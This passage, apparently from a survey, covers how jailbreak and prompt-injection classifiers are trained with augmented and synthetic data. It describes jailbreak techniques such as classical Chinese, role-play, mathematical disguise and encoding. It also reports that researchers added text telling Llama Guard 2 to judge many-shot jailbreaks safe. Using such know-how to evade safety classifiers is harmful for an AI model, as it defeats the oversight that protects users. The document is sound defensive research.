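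The many-shot results may slightly overstate the retrained classifier's performance. Llama Guard 2 blocked every ordinary many-shot jailbreak, so the researchers added text to each example that told the classifier to judge it safe. The test jailbreaks also included this text, because the original classifier would have blocked them without it. A retrained classifier could therefore have caught them by recognising the added text alone.

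### Variety or volume

Peng and colleagues changed the number of variants but kept the training set the same size, to separate the effect of variety from that of volume. When they had fewer than 1,000 variants per strategy, they repeated the data to fill the set. With no variants, the classifier trained repeatedly on the one observed jailbreak from each strategy.

Training with 1,000 variants per strategy instead of none lowered the average attack success rate across the original and altered strategies from 12% to about 1.3%. The number of training examples was the same, so the ninefold difference must come from their content.

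Repetition did achieve something. The researchers' percentages allow a rough estimate of how much. If both test sets had the same attack success rate before any retraining, and both count equally in the average, then a final rate of 1.3% implies a starting rate of

$$\frac{1.3\%}{(0.004+0.064)/2}\approx 38\%$$

where 0.004 and 0.064 are the shares of successful attacks that remained on the original and altered strategies. On that assumption, six jailbreaks repeated thousands of times brought the rate from about 38% to 12%, and variety brought it down the rest of the way.

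The control does not show which kind of variety helped. The repeated jailbreak always contained the same request, while the variants covered many requests and also reworded the wrapper. A plain template that put the same range of requests into the observed wrapper could have produced part of the improvement with almost no compute. Adding that condition to the experiment would show how much the language model's rewriting contributes.

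Variety helped the other defences less. It roughly halved the attack success rate against the text patterns and the embedding classifier, and barely helped the defensive suffix.

Using a stronger model to generate variants helped less than generating more of them. The researchers compared generators with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Compared with the weakest generator, the strongest lowered the success rate of attacks against the fine-tuned classifier by about 40%, but some more capable models did worse than less capable ones. The other defences hardly benefited from stronger generators. The researchers suggest that a more capable model's safety training may be harder to bypass, or that its prompts may be less varied. For a developer with a limited budget, it seems better to generate many variants with a moderately capable model than a few with the best one.

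Some variants did not make the request they were supposed to make. One was meant to ask for bomb-making instructions but asked how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency, so its jailbreak wrapper now contains a harmless request. Another, which the researchers present as a good copy, asks about self-harm instead of identity theft. Its jailbreak label is still correct, but a developer who counts examples by topic would get the wrong totals. The researchers describe no filter for failed variants, so the classifier did well despite some mismatched labels in its training data.

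### What happened to harmless prompts

Peng and colleagues report that all five defences refused more harmless prompts than the original system, but the increase was very small for the fine-tuned classifier. They had reset its threshold to hold refusals constant, so its better detection didn't come from flagging more prompts of every kind.

However, they set the threshold on the training data. A classifier usually separates the prompts it trained on better than new ones, so a threshold that gives the right refusal rate on the training set can give a higher rate on new prompts. That may explain the small increase.

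More seriously, the benign prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat. The original Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, so the retrained classifier had an advantage on the test unrelated to jailbreaks. The researchers acknowledge that this probably accounts for some of the result. A service with different users might see more false positives, and benign prompts from another source would have been a better test.

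WildChat isn't entirely benign either. At the rate Piet and colleagues found, a random sample of 6,000 prompts would include about 16 jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues used prompts that had passed two automatic filters for inappropriate content, which should have removed some of these, but a politely worded jailbreak could pass both. Any that remain would train the classifier to let jailbreaks through if they are in the training set, and would make correct refusals look like false positives if they are in the test set.

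Ordinary WildChat prompts are also a poor test of whether a classifier blocks harmless role-plays or harmless encoded text. A classifier could block every prompt in Morse code and still have a low refusal rate on WildChat, because very few prompts there use Morse code.

### Generating new harmful requests

Proliferation starts from a known technique and varies its wording. A developer can also use a language model to write new harmful requests, which increases $n$ in the template arithmetic instead of $m$. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) did this to train a classifier small enough for a phone. It trained a DeBERTa model with 435 million parameters to imitate Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion.

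The researchers asked Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, to write harmful requests similar to examples from WildGuardMix. In a test of 10,000 attempts, it produced a request only 13% of the time and otherwise refused. When the researchers supplied the opening words of its reply, it produced one 97% of the time. They generated 100,000 requests this way and paired each with a refusal, a harmful reply and an empty reply. Llama Guard 3 then labelled every pair.

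This last step differs from ordinary augmentation, in which a copy inherits its seed's label. If the generator writes a harmless request by mistake, Llama Guard 3 can label it correctly. On the other hand, the small classifier learns the large one's errors. Its training loss was

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,f_\theta\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f_\theta,y\big)$$

where $p$ is the large classifier's estimate of the probability of harm, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the small classifier's estimate is from it, $y$ is the label, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The researchers got the best results by rounding $p$ to 0 or 1. For a generated example, $y$ is also the large classifier's verdict, so both terms then become the ordinary loss on that verdict.

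The table compares the generated requests with Wei and Zou's simple word edits. It gives the same small classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall.

| Test set | No augmentation | Word edits | Generated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.787 | 0.839 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | 0.684 | 0.714 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | 0.881 | 0.879 | 0.884 |
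| WildGuardMix | 0.834 | 0.832 | 0.827 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.816 | 0.836 |

The classifier improved on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, where it judges a prompt without a reply. Its performance barely changed on HarmBench and WildGuardMix, where it judges a prompt and reply together. The original training data also came from WildGuardMix, so the classifier already had suitable examples for that test.

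The average F1 score rose much less, from 0.727 to 0.736, and the word edits lowered it to 0.713. F1 is calculated at one threshold, while the area under the curve covers all of them, so augmentation may have improved the ranking of prompts without improving classification at the default threshold. Neither measure gives the false-positive rate.

The generated requests were more varied than the originals. Automatically grouping similar prompts produced 65 clusters in WildGuardMix alone and 332 after the researchers added the generated requests. But the benefit of each additional batch shrank as the synthetic set grew from 20,000 to 100,000, possibly because the generator began to repeat itself. As with proliferation, a larger generator wasn't necessarily better. Lee and colleagues tried six generators, and the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, gave the highest average area under the curve.

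One of their experiments shows the limits of adding requests. After training on the 100,000 new requests, the small classifier still failed on CipherChat, a set of encoded harmful requests and replies, with an area under the curve below 0.5. The researchers then trained it further on CipherChat's 25 pairs, mixed with ordinary WildGuardMix examples. This raised its area under the curve above 0.9 on CipherChat, while its result on WildGuardMix stayed above 0.8. A few examples of the missing technique helped more on CipherChat than the 100,000 ordinary requests did, though 25 pairs are too few to show how well the classifier handles encoded text in general.

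Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes training input and output classifiers on synthetic data generated from a list of permitted and forbidden content, along with augmented examples and large pools of benign text.

In *GRAID*, Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) generated harmful prompts for the narrower task of sorting harmful text into four topics, including violence and illegal activities. Their classifiers have no benign class, so the study can't show whether generated data improves jailbreak detection or causes false positives. The researchers also removed some likely jailbreaks from the data because those prompts didn't fit the topics.

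Their experiment compared classifiers trained on checked examples with classifiers trained on the same number of examples taken straight from the generator. To produce the checked examples, a language model rewrote each example, and automatic checks tested whether the new version differed enough from the original, kept its topic and followed the instructions. Versions that failed went back for rewriting. Across two models and two datasets, F1 was between 0.68 and 0.77 with checked examples and between 0.63 and 0.76 with unchecked ones. Checked examples did better in all four comparisons, by 1 to 5 points. Since the checks covered variety as well as topic, it isn't clear how much of the advantage came from more accurate labels.

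### A classifier that retrains on new attacks

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, generates training examples as part of its regular updates to a commercial classifier. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work there, report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* on six updates between April and June 2026. Three dealt with new jailbreak techniques: rewriting requests in classical Chinese, role-play, and disguising requests as mathematics. The other three dealt with harmful topics that the classifier hadn't covered.

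An update for a new technique works as follows:

1. Staff confirm the technique, describe it and collect at least 30 examples.
2. A language model turns the examples into a set of rewriting rules. For classical Chinese, the rules change the style of the language, replace explicit terms with allusions, add a literary or scholarly frame, and vary details such as honorifics.
3. A program draws plainly worded requests from a pool of more than 50,000 harmful and 50,000 benign ones. Language models apply several of the rules in sequence to each request, and the result keeps the request's label.
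4. Automatic checks look for wrong labels and malformed examples, make sure that the batch covers ten categories of harm, and require 20% to 30% of the benign examples to be close to harmful ones.
5. The current classifier judges every example, and the system keeps those it finds difficult along with some of the easy ones.

Step 3 is composition as described above. The system applies the framing rule to only some examples, because too much framing can remove the harmful intent. It also discards a harmful example if a reader could take it for a discussion of history or literature. Benign requests go through the same rules so the classifier learns that classical Chinese isn't harmful in itself.

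Each update starts with about 4,000 examples, half of them harmful. In step 5, the current classifier classifies each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the classifier gets it wrong even once or if its average confidence is 80% or less. The system keeps all the hard examples. If there are enough easy examples, it also adds half as many of them as hard ones for the label that the classifier handles better, and a quarter as many for the other label.

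The published totals for role-play show how this works. The batch had 1,674 hard examples, and the system added 561 easy ones. The original classifier flagged too many benign role-plays, so benign was the label it handled worse. With $b$ hard benign examples and $h$ hard harmful ones,

$$b+h=1674 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25\,b+0.5\,h=561$$

which gives 1,104 benign and 570 harmful. After adding the easy examples, the training batch had about 1,380 benign role-plays and 855 harmful ones. "Balancing" here means favouring the kind of example that the classifier gets wrong, and the two classes end up unequal.

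The researchers tested several versions of this step on 1,260 harmful and 643 benign role-plays:

| Training examples from the role-play batch | Number | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 0 | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard only | 1,674 | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard, plus easy ones as designed | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| Hard, plus easy ones with the proportions reversed | 2,368 | 95.3% | 1.4% |

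The original classifier already caught nearly all the harmful role-plays, but it also flagged two-thirds of the benign ones. Training hardly changed recall and removed almost all the false positives, so most of the improvement came from the benign examples. Training on selected examples took less time than training on the full batch but didn't make the classifier more accurate. The two trained classifiers differ by one missed jailbreak and two false positives.

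The paper also reports an F1 score of 89.37 for the version with only hard examples, the same as its recall. But the recall and false-positive rate in the table give an F1 of about 93.6, so at least one of the figures must be a misprint. The harm from leaving out easy examples may be smaller than the paper claims.

### Results on new and old attacks

After each update, the system tests the new classifier. It deploys the classifier if the F1 score on the new problem is at least 95 and the score on each earlier problem has dropped by no more than 5 points. If the new score is below 90, the system generates more data. In the remaining cases, it adds a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the classifier for correct verdicts. The table shows F1 for the three jailbreak techniques in the order Sangfor added them.

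| Technique | Original classifier | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Performance on older techniques held up. Classical Chinese and role-play each lost no more than 0.6 points between their own updates and the end. Each update retrains the model from its starting point on all the data kept so far, which helps keep it from forgetting earlier attacks.

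As expected from the template arithmetic, training on one technique helped little with the others. Five updates, two of them for jailbreaks, raised the score on mathematical disguises only from 58.0 to 68.7. The update with mathematical examples then raised it to 97.0.

Reinforcement learning contributed to two of these results. Without it, the score after the update was 92.7 for classical Chinese and 93.5 for role-play, so generated data accounts for most of the improvement in both. Ming and colleagues don't report a classifier trained on just the 30 or more original examples, so their study measures the benefit of generation less directly than Peng and colleagues' control does.

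The test data comes from Sangfor's customers. According to the researchers, it consists of harmful prompts the classifier had let through and benign ones it had wrongly flagged, plus some benign prompts staff wrote. Testing on a classifier's past mistakes makes the original classifier look worse than it would on ordinary traffic. The selection can't have been very strict, though, because the original caught 97.4% of the harmful role-plays.

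The researchers also tested the final classifier on jailbreaks from three published attack methods, one for each technique. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so, as with AdvBench, the F1 scores convert directly to recall:

| Published attack | Technique | Recall, original classifier | Recall, after all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-BOS | Classical Chinese | 60% | 89% |
| DeepInception | Role-play | 70% | 94% |
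| LogicBreak | Mathematical disguise | 56% | 86% |

The improvement carries over to jailbreaks from outside the company, but the final classifier still misses about one in seven of the LogicBreak prompts.

For benign traffic, the evidence is thinner. The paper gives false-positive rates only for role-play and for gambling, one of the new harmful topics, where the rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. For the other two jailbreak techniques, F1 sets an upper limit. With $P$ harmful prompts in the test, the number of false positives can't exceed

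$$2P\left(\frac{1}{F_1}-1\right)$$

because any missed jailbreak would leave room for fewer of them. In the final version, this allows a false-positive rate of up to 9% on benign classical Chinese and 5% on benign mathematics. The true rates are probably lower, but they could still be too high for a service whose users often write in these styles.

Over the six updates, F1 scores on six general safety benchmarks changed by between -0.2 and +3.0 points, including a rise from 79.7 to 82.7 on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. General performance doesn't seem to have suffered, although an F1 score can stay the same while false positives rise and missed attacks fall.

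The researchers repeated all six updates with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Final scores on the three techniques ranged from 95.6 to 98.7, so the method doesn't depend on one particular model.

An update takes about 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, and needs two hours of staff time. The company's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new problems without staff taking over. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a low-resource language, because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages. The system also covers only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't yet generate training data for jailbreaks that build up over several turns.

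## Checking labels and adding matched benign examples

Sangfor's classifier flagged two-thirds of harmless role-plays until the company trained it on harmless role-plays as well as harmful ones. Augmentation can cause such false alarms in two ways. One is label drift, where a harmful request becomes harmless when rewritten but keeps the harmful label. The other is a shortcut, which can arise even when every label is correct. If only the harmful prompts were transformed, the classifier can learn to flag the wrapper or the language. Developers check labels to address drift. To address shortcuts, they add matched benign examples, which are harmless prompts that share the wording, language or wrapper of the jailbreaks.

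### 400 wrong labels from 1,000 seeds

Suppose a developer makes five copies of each of 1,000 harmful seeds, and 8% of the copies lose their harmful meaning. The number of wrong labels is

$$1{,}000\times 5\times 0.08 = 400$$

With the seeds included, the training set has 6,000 examples labelled as jailbreaks, and 6.7% of those labels are wrong. This may be worse than it sounds because the errors resemble one another. Most are harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak, like the variant in Peng and colleagues' data about a community warning device instead of a bomb.

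Suppose the benign part of the training set has only 100 prompts of this kind. The classifier then sees 500 harmless requests in jailbreak style, 400 of them with the wrong label. If it can't tell them apart, the usual training loss is lowest when it gives them all a score equal to the share labelled as jailbreaks:

$$\frac{400}{400+100}=0.8$$

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag them all. The developer would need more than 400 correctly labelled examples to bring the score below the threshold.

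Drift in the test set also distorts the results. If 8% of the test "jailbreaks" are harmless, a perfect classifier appears to have 92% recall, while one that flags every prompt scores 100%.

Augmentation can also make benign prompts harmful. A model that rewrites a harmless question in the style of a jailbreak may add a harmful detail, and if the prompt keeps its benign label, the classifier learns to let such prompts through.

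### What an empty cell teaches

To see how a shortcut arises, suppose the developer puts 1,000 harmful requests into wrappers but leaves the benign requests as they are:

| | Harmful request | Benign request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrapped | 1,000 | 0 |

All the wrapped prompts are harmful, so the classifier can label them correctly from the wrapper alone. It needs the request only for prompts without a wrapper. If the developer also removes the plain harmful requests, the presence or absence of a wrapper predicts every label. Translation causes the same problem if only the harmful prompts are in Bengali.

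Adding 1,000 wrapped benign requests removes this advantage, because a classifier that flagged every wrapper would be wrong on half the wrapped prompts. Adding only 100 helps less, because harmful prompts would still outnumber benign ones ten to one among the wrapped prompts, compared with equal numbers among the plain ones. The wrapper would therefore remain strong evidence of harm.

Developers who want to flag every jailbreak wrapper can't label a wrapped prompt benign, even if the request inside is harmless. Their benign examples need to be harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks but don't try to get around a model's rules, such as an ordinary role-play for a story or a question about how jailbreaks work.

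A test made the same way as the training data won't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found an extreme case in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They studied probes, simple classifiers that use an AI agent's internal activations, to detect whether an email or file the agent has just read contains an attacker's instructions. In the standard test, a classifier that used only seven numbers about the conversation's length and the agent's position in it reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. Its AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when the researchers compared each attack with the same point in a conversation without the attack.

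### Similarity scores and judge models

The check for drift that takes the least compute compares a copy with its seed, usually through embeddings, and discards the copy if the two are not similar enough. This catches a paraphrase that has changed the subject but can miss a small change that reverses the meaning. "How to write a scam email" and "how to recognise a scam email" share a subject and most of their words, but only the first is a harmful request. A stricter threshold may still let such pairs through, and it removes the copies with the most varied wording.

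*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a way to check a prompt's topic and harm separately. The researchers collected 105,438 examples of jailbreak tactics from real chats and grouped them into 5,688 types. A language model then applied several tactics to a plain request. One small classifier discarded prompts that had left the original topic, and another discarded those that no longer carried enough risk.

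The researchers measured the average number of attempts needed to jailbreak Vicuna 7B, a small open model. It fell from 3.64 with no checks to 2.95 with the topic check, 2.62 with the risk check and 2.46 with both. The risk check helped more, which suggests that many of the weak drafts were on topic and would probably have passed a similarity check. This is only indirect evidence about labels, because a prompt can be harmful and still fail to jailbreak the model.

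Developers can also ask a large language model to judge whether each copy is still harmful. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to label training data and compared its labels with the majority view of human annotators on 500 items. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on whether the prompt was harmful in 92% of cases and on whether the reply was harmful in 82%. The disagreements aren't all GPT-4's mistakes, because the annotators also disagreed with one another. On the project's test set, their agreement about harmful prompts was only 0.55, where 1 is perfect.

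Even an imperfect judge can remove most of the drift. Suppose it rejects 90% of the drifted copies and 5% of the good ones. Of the 5,000 copies in the example, it keeps 40 drifted and 4,370 good ones, which cuts the error rate from 8% to 0.9%. A second judge of the same quality would leave only four drifted copies if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. But the two probably make some of the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same model family.

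A judge may also have learned the shortcut the developer wants to avoid. If it labels every role-play harmful, it will approve the drifted role-plays and reject the harmless ones meant as matched benign examples. The developer can test for this by giving the judge known harmless requests in each wrapper. It may also help to show the judge the original request and ask whether the copy still makes the same request, since that question doesn't depend on whether the wrapper looks suspicious.

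### When a jailbreak no longer works

A developer can send each copy to a target model and keep only those that obtain harmful content, as MLJailDe's filter does for translated jailbreaks. But a jailbreak can fail because its meaning drifted or because the target resisted it. The right label depends on which happened:

| What happened to the copy | "Successful jailbreak" | "Attempted jailbreak" |
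|---|---|---|
| Still harmful, and the target complied | Correct | Correct |
| Still harmful, but the target refused | Wrong | Correct |
| Became harmless, and the target answered | Wrong | Wrong |
| Became harmless, but the target refused anyway | Wrong | Wrong |

The target refuses in the second and fourth rows, so its reply alone isn't enough to distinguish a failed attempt from a harmless request. A failed attempt should still be labeled "attempt" because the user tried to get harmful content.

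Filtering for success can therefore discard a lot of good data. In the example, 4,600 copies are still harmful. If a third of them succeed, the filter removes about 3,070 correctly labelled attempts along with the 400 drifted copies. It may also keep a drifted copy if the judge mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one.

The equivalent for benign prompts is to keep only those that a model answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this with WildJailbreak, the WildTeaming project's collection, to find suitable answers for training a chat model. The model refused harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks 17.5% of the time. The researchers tried each prompt four times and kept the 91% that the model answered at least once.

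If refusals were random, about 0.1% of the prompts would have failed all four times ($0.175^4$), but 9% did, so the model consistently refused certain prompts. Some may be harmful prompts with the wrong label. Others may be harmless prompts that look especially suspicious, which are among the most useful examples for a classifier. Having a person read them would be better than discarding them automatically.

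The same concern applies to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which generated 18 types of benign prompts that sound dangerous, including those that use words with two meanings, figures of speech or satire. It then removed any prompts that the target model did not properly answer.

### Human samples, refusals and near-duplicates

Reading a random sample estimates how much drift there is, but it finds only the errors in that sample. With an 8% error rate, a sample of 200 copies would contain about 16 errors. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 13%, or about 250 to 630 wrong labels among the 5,000 copies.

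An average can also hide one bad transformation. Suppose the five copies of each seed come from five different transformations. If four never change the meaning and the fifth changes it 40% of the time, the average is still 8%. Sampling each transformation separately would show the problem. The developer could then drop the bad one, which would remove all 400 errors but also 600 good copies.

Language models sometimes refuse to rewrite a harmful prompt, and a program may save the refusal as if it were the rewritten prompt. An input classifier trained on these refusals would learn to label apologies as jailbreaks. Filtering for common refusal phrases removes most of them, but it misses rewrites in which the model leaves out the harmful part without saying so.

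Near-duplicates add little variety and give extra weight to whatever they repeat. *Safety for Whom?* rejected a new prompt if its similarity to another of the same kind reached 0.85. Such checks can miss paraphrases. Developers should run them separately within each class, because a harmless prompt that closely resembles a jailbreak is a useful matched example, and removing it as a duplicate would bring back the shortcut. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes an Ant Group team's safety classifiers for AI agents, therefore removes near-duplicates among risky prompts and among benign ones separately.

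### Hard examples are more likely to be mislabelled

Some developers look for altered prompts that the current classifier gets wrong. In *DARWIN* (2026), an attack program disguises both harmful and benign prompts, which fills all four cells of the table. For each prompt, it tries several disguises meant to preserve the original intent and keeps the first one that the classifier gets wrong.

This kind of search can select wrong labels. A harmful prompt that has become harmless still carries the harmful label, so when the classifier correctly passes it, the program counts a mistake. Suppose 8% of rewrites drift, and the classifier flags 95% of the harmful ones and passes 95% of the drifted ones. The share of apparent mistakes that are really label errors is

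$$\frac{0.08\times0.95}{0.08\times0.95+0.92\times0.05}\approx 62\%$$

So a drift rate of 8% among all rewrites becomes 62% among the supposedly hard examples. This rate rises as the classifier improves, because it makes fewer real mistakes. Sangfor's method also favours examples that the classifier gets wrong, though it checks the labels before selecting examples. Checking the labels again after selection makes sense, because there are fewer examples to read and a larger share of the labels is likely to be wrong.

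### WildJailbreak and WildGuard

WildJailbreak (2024) contains 262,000 prompts with replies, including both harmful and benign prompts in plain and adversarial forms. The researchers made the adversarial benign prompts by applying the same jailbreak tactics to harmless requests. *DACE* (2026) includes a similar step, in which a language model rewrites a harmless prompt to resemble a jailbreak without adding harmful intent.

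The training data for WildGuard, a classifier from an overlapping group of researchers, also includes all four. These are the counts for synthetic prompts that appear without a reply:

| | Harmful | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10,451 | 3,086 |
| Adversarial | 11,289 | 11,411 |

The adversarial prompts are split almost evenly between harmful and benign, so an adversarial style alone doesn't indicate harm. Plain harmful prompts outnumber plain benign ones by more than three to one, although benign prompts from other sources make up much of the difference. Many of the plain benign prompts are also matched examples, which GPT-4 wrote to look unsafe or to discuss sensitive subjects harmlessly.

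Rao and colleagues tested several classifiers as filters for a chat model that had no special safety training, using 2,000 harmful and 250 benign adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. The filters could block either the prompt or the reply.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 12.4% | 16.0% |
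| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 4.4% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive version | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |

WildGuard had the lowest attack success rate and the fewest refusals of any filter. Its 0.4% refusal rate is one refusal in 250, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.2%. The same method produced its adversarial training prompts and the test prompts, which gave it an advantage.

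The study doesn't show how much the benign examples contributed, because the researchers removed all the synthetic adversarial prompts from training at once, both harmful and benign. F1 on adversarial test prompts then fell from 85.5 to 77.1.

The evidence for including plain synthetic prompts is mixed, although Rao and colleagues describe every part of the training data as essential. Removing these prompts lowered average F1 for harmful prompts on public benchmarks from 86.1 to 83.6 but raised F1 on the researchers' own test from 88.9 to 89.8. A clearer experiment would remove only the adversarial benign prompts and measure recall and false positives separately.

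### Adding one kind of benign example at a time

Kale and Vishwanath ran an experiment of this sort on prompt injections. They kept the classifier the same and varied the examples added to its training data. One kind, a "clean twin", is the same point in the same task without the attack. Another, a "look-alike", has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also tested on harmless instructions to people, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a meeting, which never appeared in training.

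The table gives the share of each kind that the classifier wrongly flagged at its default threshold, as the median over six language models:

| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean examples from other points | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

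Clean examples from other points in the conversation helped much less than the same number of twins, so close matching matters. Each type of example mainly reduced false alarms on that type. Adding twins hardly reduced false alarms on look-alikes, and adding look-alikes still left more than a third of the twins flagged. For a jailbreak classifier, the closest equivalent of a look-alike is a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper, and these results suggest that plain benign prompts can't replace it.

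The matched examples reduced false alarms and also improved detection when the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal traffic in the training applications. In those applications, the classifier caught 95% of successful attacks with the examples and 91% without them. In new applications, it caught 82% with them and 69% without. At the default threshold, however, it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text in new applications, compared with 89% without the matched examples. The examples had lowered its scores overall, so developers should reset the threshold after adding benign data.

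All the look-alikes used one wrapper, and the benefit only partly carried over to others. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other wrappers that had appeared in training only in attacks, the classifier still flagged 49% of them, down from 92%. The remedy is to make benign examples in every wrapper.

The method also helped a simple classifier that used weighted word counts. In familiar applications, its false alarm rate on look-alikes fell from 81% to 4%. This classifier is closer to an ordinary jailbreak classifier, which usually has only the text to use.

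### Trigger words and unfamiliar benign prompts

Classifiers can also learn to rely on single words as shortcuts. *InjecGuard* (2024) describes prompt-injection detectors that treated words such as "ignore" as evidence of an attack even in harmless sentences. The paper calls this over-defence and introduces NotInject, a test made of benign prompts that contain words common in attacks.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false-positive rates for newer safety classifiers on prompts with one, two or three trigger words. The percentages imply 113 prompts in each group. A Granite model's rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only one prompt across all three groups.

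Many jailbreaks tell a model to ignore its rules, so they share some of this vocabulary, and a classifier trained on them could easily learn the same kind of shortcut. But the rates on NotInject don't apply to jailbreaks, which also use role-play, encoding and other techniques that a list of words doesn't cover.

Adding benign prompts with suspicious vocabulary to the training data works well on similar prompts but may help little on others. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two small prompt-injection classifiers with and without 419 such examples, five times each. They tested them on 600 benign prompts written for the study and 872 from public collections, chosen because they mention security, instructions or related topics.

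| Benign test prompts | DeBERTa, before | After | DistilBERT, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the study | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The examples almost eliminated false positives on the prompts they resembled. On the public prompts, DeBERTa's false positive rate barely changed, and DistilBERT's drop could be due to chance, since it varied widely between training runs. Both classifiers kept their F1 on ordinary test data, but it fell by one to three points on text from fields such as law and medicine.

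The failure was not due to the threshold, the number of added examples, or wrong labels. DeBERTa gave about a third of all these benign test prompts a score of at least 0.9, so raising the threshold enough to pass them would also let many attacks through. Increasing the number of added examples from 100 to 419 did not steadily improve results on the public prompts. Two people independently labelled 200 of the test prompts and disagreed only once about whether a prompt was benign.

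The public prompts were deliberately chosen to be difficult. On ordinary benign test data, DeBERTa's false-positive rate was only 1.2% before the extra examples were added. Still, Shire and Kim show that a developer who writes benign examples and test prompts in the same style can wrongly conclude that the problem is solved. They didn't test whether adding examples from public collections would have worked better, but that is the obvious thing to try. The developer should keep at least one source of benign prompts entirely out of training to see whether the improvement carries over to it.

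### Writing risky and benign prompts in pairs

The Ant Group team gave each of 74 open models a description of a risk and had it write pairs of prompts with similar wording, one risky and one benign. A larger model then labelled every prompt, and the team discarded those whose new label differed from the intended one. The team repeated this check after translation, and a still larger model gave a final verdict. Both checking models belong to the Qwen3.5 family, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

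*SingGuard-NSFA* covers prompt injections, jailbreaks and dangerous actions by agents, but leaves out harmful content such as violence. For its fast prompt-injection and jailbreak classifier, the team combined 106,265 risky examples with three kinds of negative:

- 88,400 paired benign prompts
- 99,724 prompts with other risks
- 115,197 other benign prompts

The prompts with other risks are negatives only for this classifier. They train it not to label a plain request for malware, for example, as a jailbreak, even though the request is harmful. Separate classifiers handle the other risks.

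The team reports precision and recall but no false-positive rates. These follow from the numbers of risky and benign prompts in the tests. The table includes the largest model in its slower, more accurate mode and some of its competitors:

| Classifier | Recall, own test | False positives, own test | Recall, public sources | False positives, public sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-NSFA, 9B | 98.6% | 4.2% | 97.6% | 33% |
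| AgentDoG1.5 | 90.1% | 19.6% | 99.5% | 73% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 52.5% | 2.3% | 87.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 47.7% | 0.5% | 63.0% | 40% |

The SingGuard-NSFA model had the fewest false positives of the four on the public sources, but it still flagged a third of the benign prompts. As in Shire and Kim's study, the false-positive rate was far higher on prompts from other sources.

However, some of those prompts may have the wrong label. The team chose its seeds from attack benchmarks and kept only those with an identifiable risk, yet about a third of the finished test set is labelled benign. A simple majority of seven models decides each label, so even a 4–3 split counts as settled. The seven include the two models that checked the training labels, which could favour SingGuard-NSFA in both tests.

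The study has no classifier trained without the paired benign prompts, so it can't show how much they helped.

### Making harmful prompts from real benign ones

A developer with plenty of real benign prompts but few attacks can generate attacks from the benign prompts instead. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) did this in *Fence* for two applications at JPMorgan Chase, including a search engine for financial reports. For the prompt-injection classifier, they took 500 harmless queries from the company's logs and generated 500 harmful ones from them, half specific to the application and half general prompt injections.

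One language model writes the harmful prompts, from scratch or by altering a real query. A second model receives a real prompt and a generated one, guesses which is generated, and explains why. A third uses those explanations to improve the first model's instructions, so that the next batch looks more like real traffic. This helps match the two classes in style as well as subject.

The second model checks only whether a prompt looks real, not whether it is harmful. Because all the real prompts in the process are harmless, making the generated prompts resemble them could produce some harmless prompts that are still labeled harmful.

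All the benign training prompts are real and all the harmful ones are synthetic, so the classifier might also learn to recognise machine-written text. The reverse happened with the second model, which had to tell real prompts from generated ones. When the researchers tried to improve its instructions too, the instructions gradually shifted to telling safe prompts from harmful ones, because that was an easy way to separate real from generated. The researchers therefore left the original instructions unchanged.

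They tested the finished classifier only on real queries, which people had labelled as safe (467) or unsafe (114). A classifier that had learned only to recognise machine-written text would have done badly on these queries. Their classifier had an accuracy of 95% and a macro F1 of 0.92 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes). When the generator wrote the training prompts in a single pass, without feedback from the second model, accuracy was 92% and macro F1 was 0.86.

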